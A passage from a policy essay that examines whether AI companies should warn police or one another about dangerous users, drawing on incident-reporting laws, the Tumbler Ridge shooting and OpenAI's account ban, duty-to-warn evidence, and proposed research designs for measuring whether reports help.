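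| New York | From 1 January 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours | No general duty to keep them | No general duty |

These reports cover less than their names suggest. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act mainly covers stolen models, models that escape control and disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. A user describing a shooting to a chatbot would not normally count. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Both states also require companion chatbots to have a procedure that directs users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. That helps users who are willing to take advice, but it does not alert anyone else to the danger.

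Article 18 of the other EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of something suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This clearly covers a site that stores what its users post, but it is less certain whether it covers a private conversation with a chatbot.

Companies have few duties to warn one another. For a high-risk system in the EU, a deployer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the provider, and a provider that finds its system breaks the rules will have to tell its distributors and deployers. Neither duty would have made OpenAI warn FoloToy's next supplier.

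Firms can share warnings voluntarily. Since 2023, several large technology companies have used a programme called Lantern to share signals, such as email addresses and usernames, about accounts that broke their rules on child sexual exploitation. A company that receives a signal is supposed to investigate the account itself before acting, which makes a second flag more likely to be new evidence than a repeat of the first. AI developers could set up a similar scheme to warn one another about toymakers.

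### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The victims were the attacker's mother and 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*).

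OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed the account and banned it for breaking the company's rules, but they did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the police named the attacker, OpenAI found a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. Vennavally-Rao reports that OpenAI has not told the journalist investigating the case whether its systems ever flagged that account.

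*The Wall Street Journal* reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police in 2025. The victims' lawsuits go further, alleging that the safety team judged the threat credible and the company overruled the team, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). Families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more in September, according to *The New York Times* (2026). Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

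The case for warning the police rests partly on judgements made before the shooting. If the *Journal* is right, staff who had read the conversations thought in 2025 that the police should know. OpenAI had also begun to loosen its criteria before O'Leary wrote, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon and a time. She wrote that it would refer the account under the new criteria. Her judgement came after the shooting, so it is weaker evidence than the staff's concerns. A company that loosens its criteria could also review accounts it has already banned. Otherwise, the change will help only with people it has yet to catch.

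It is much harder to say that a warning would have prevented the attack. Police would have received it eight months beforehand and would have needed a reason to act. According to Tech Newsday, the plaintiffs say in their lawsuits that police had dealt with the attacker before. Officers might have combined a warning from OpenAI with what they already knew, which could have made it more useful. They could also have just added it to a file, as happened with several warnings about AR.

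RED FM's *OpenAI banned Tumbler Ridge shooting suspect's account prior to attack* (2026) reports that the gaming platform Roblox also banned an account linked to the attacker, which had allegedly been used in a game promoting a virtual shooting. If Roblox noticed this before the attack, three organisations had reason for concern. Nobody has published how many other people showed a similar combination of warning signs and never hurt anyone.

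### Warning and privacy

O'Leary's letter mentions hundreds of millions of users. If a service has 500 million users and wrongly reports one in 100,000, the police will receive 5,000 reports about people who pose no danger. Some of those people will be novelists, and others will be frightened teenagers describing thoughts they would never act on. Having staff check the automated flags reduces the number, but the staff read the same conversation as the software, so their review is not an independent second signal.

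A duty to report may also change what people say. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Some other states adopted rules requiring a warning, while others only permitted one. The economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) and found that mandatory rules increased homicides by about 5%. Patients might have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists might have avoided dangerous patients. The study is direct evidence against the view that compulsory warnings save lives, but state murder rates change for many reasons, so one study of them can't settle the matter.

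This effect could be weaker or stronger for chatbots than for therapists. A chatbot may not be helping a dangerous user, in which case little is lost if that user leaves. But users can switch to a free model running on their own computer, where no company can see the conversation.

Canadian ministers asked an expert panel whether to make companies report imminent threats of violence, according to The Logic. Such a law might change little. The legal scholar Emily Laidlaw told 620 CKRM that a legal threshold was "not going to differ very much" from the one OpenAI said it already used, and that Parliament would have to draft it narrowly to protect privacy. If she is right, the main dispute is over how companies apply the threshold, and a duty to report imminent threats would not have led to a report in a case where the company saw no imminent threat.

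Michael Geist, another Canadian legal scholar, opposes using online harms law for this purpose in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way*. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* recommends covering chatbots immediately. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which covers social media and chatbots. According to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026), the bill would create a duty to act responsibly, under which companies would submit safety plans to a new commission.

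Companies could also send borderline cases to a small specialist team instead of the local police station. The team could check whether the police already knew the person or whether there were guns in the home, and delete the report if it found nothing. These checks would supply the second signal without giving AI companies access to police records. In the worked example, this would cut the visits from about 10,000 to about 180, but would miss nine more people at risk. The team would have to stay responsible for each case until it closed it or another body accepted it in writing. Otherwise, companies would treat a referral as the end of their job, much as Lancashire police did.

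On the reported facts, OpenAI had good reason to tell somebody about this account. That doesn't justify reporting everyone who discusses violence with a chatbot, because the story doesn't include the other people who did so.

### Evidence still missing

England's duty to share information began everywhere at once, so there is no area without it to use for comparison. The identifier's effect would be easier to measure if ministers introduced it in randomly chosen areas first and compared how often children there and elsewhere suffer another serious injury after a referral. Counting messages between agencies would not be enough, since an overloaded system can send more messages while protecting fewer children. Researchers may need separate legal permission to use the identifier, because the Act requires agencies to include it only where this is likely to help safeguarding work directly, and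 specifically excludes help that comes through a study or audit.

AI companies could start by publishing how many accounts they ban for violent content, how many they report to the police, and what the police find. This would show how many reports were false alarms but not how many dangerous people the companies had missed. An independent body could look for missed cases by checking whether any AI company had flagged people convicted of serious violence before they committed it. It could also follow a random sample of banned users whom nobody reported. If 10 out of 10,000 later committed serious violence, a ban alone would be a very weak reason to call the police. The body could publish only totals, so companies would learn nothing new about any individual.

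Neither figure would show whether a warning changes what happens next. Researchers could test that by comparing people just above and just below the threshold for reporting. Suppose a company scores each flagged account from 0 to 100 and reports those that score 80 or more. People who score 79 and 81 are probably very similar, except that the company reports only the second group. If the reported group later commits less violence, the reports are probably helping. Serious attacks are so rare that researchers would have to combine several companies' data and include lesser events, such as threats and assaults. If they had enough cases and still found no difference, it would be hard to justify lowering the threshold to 70.
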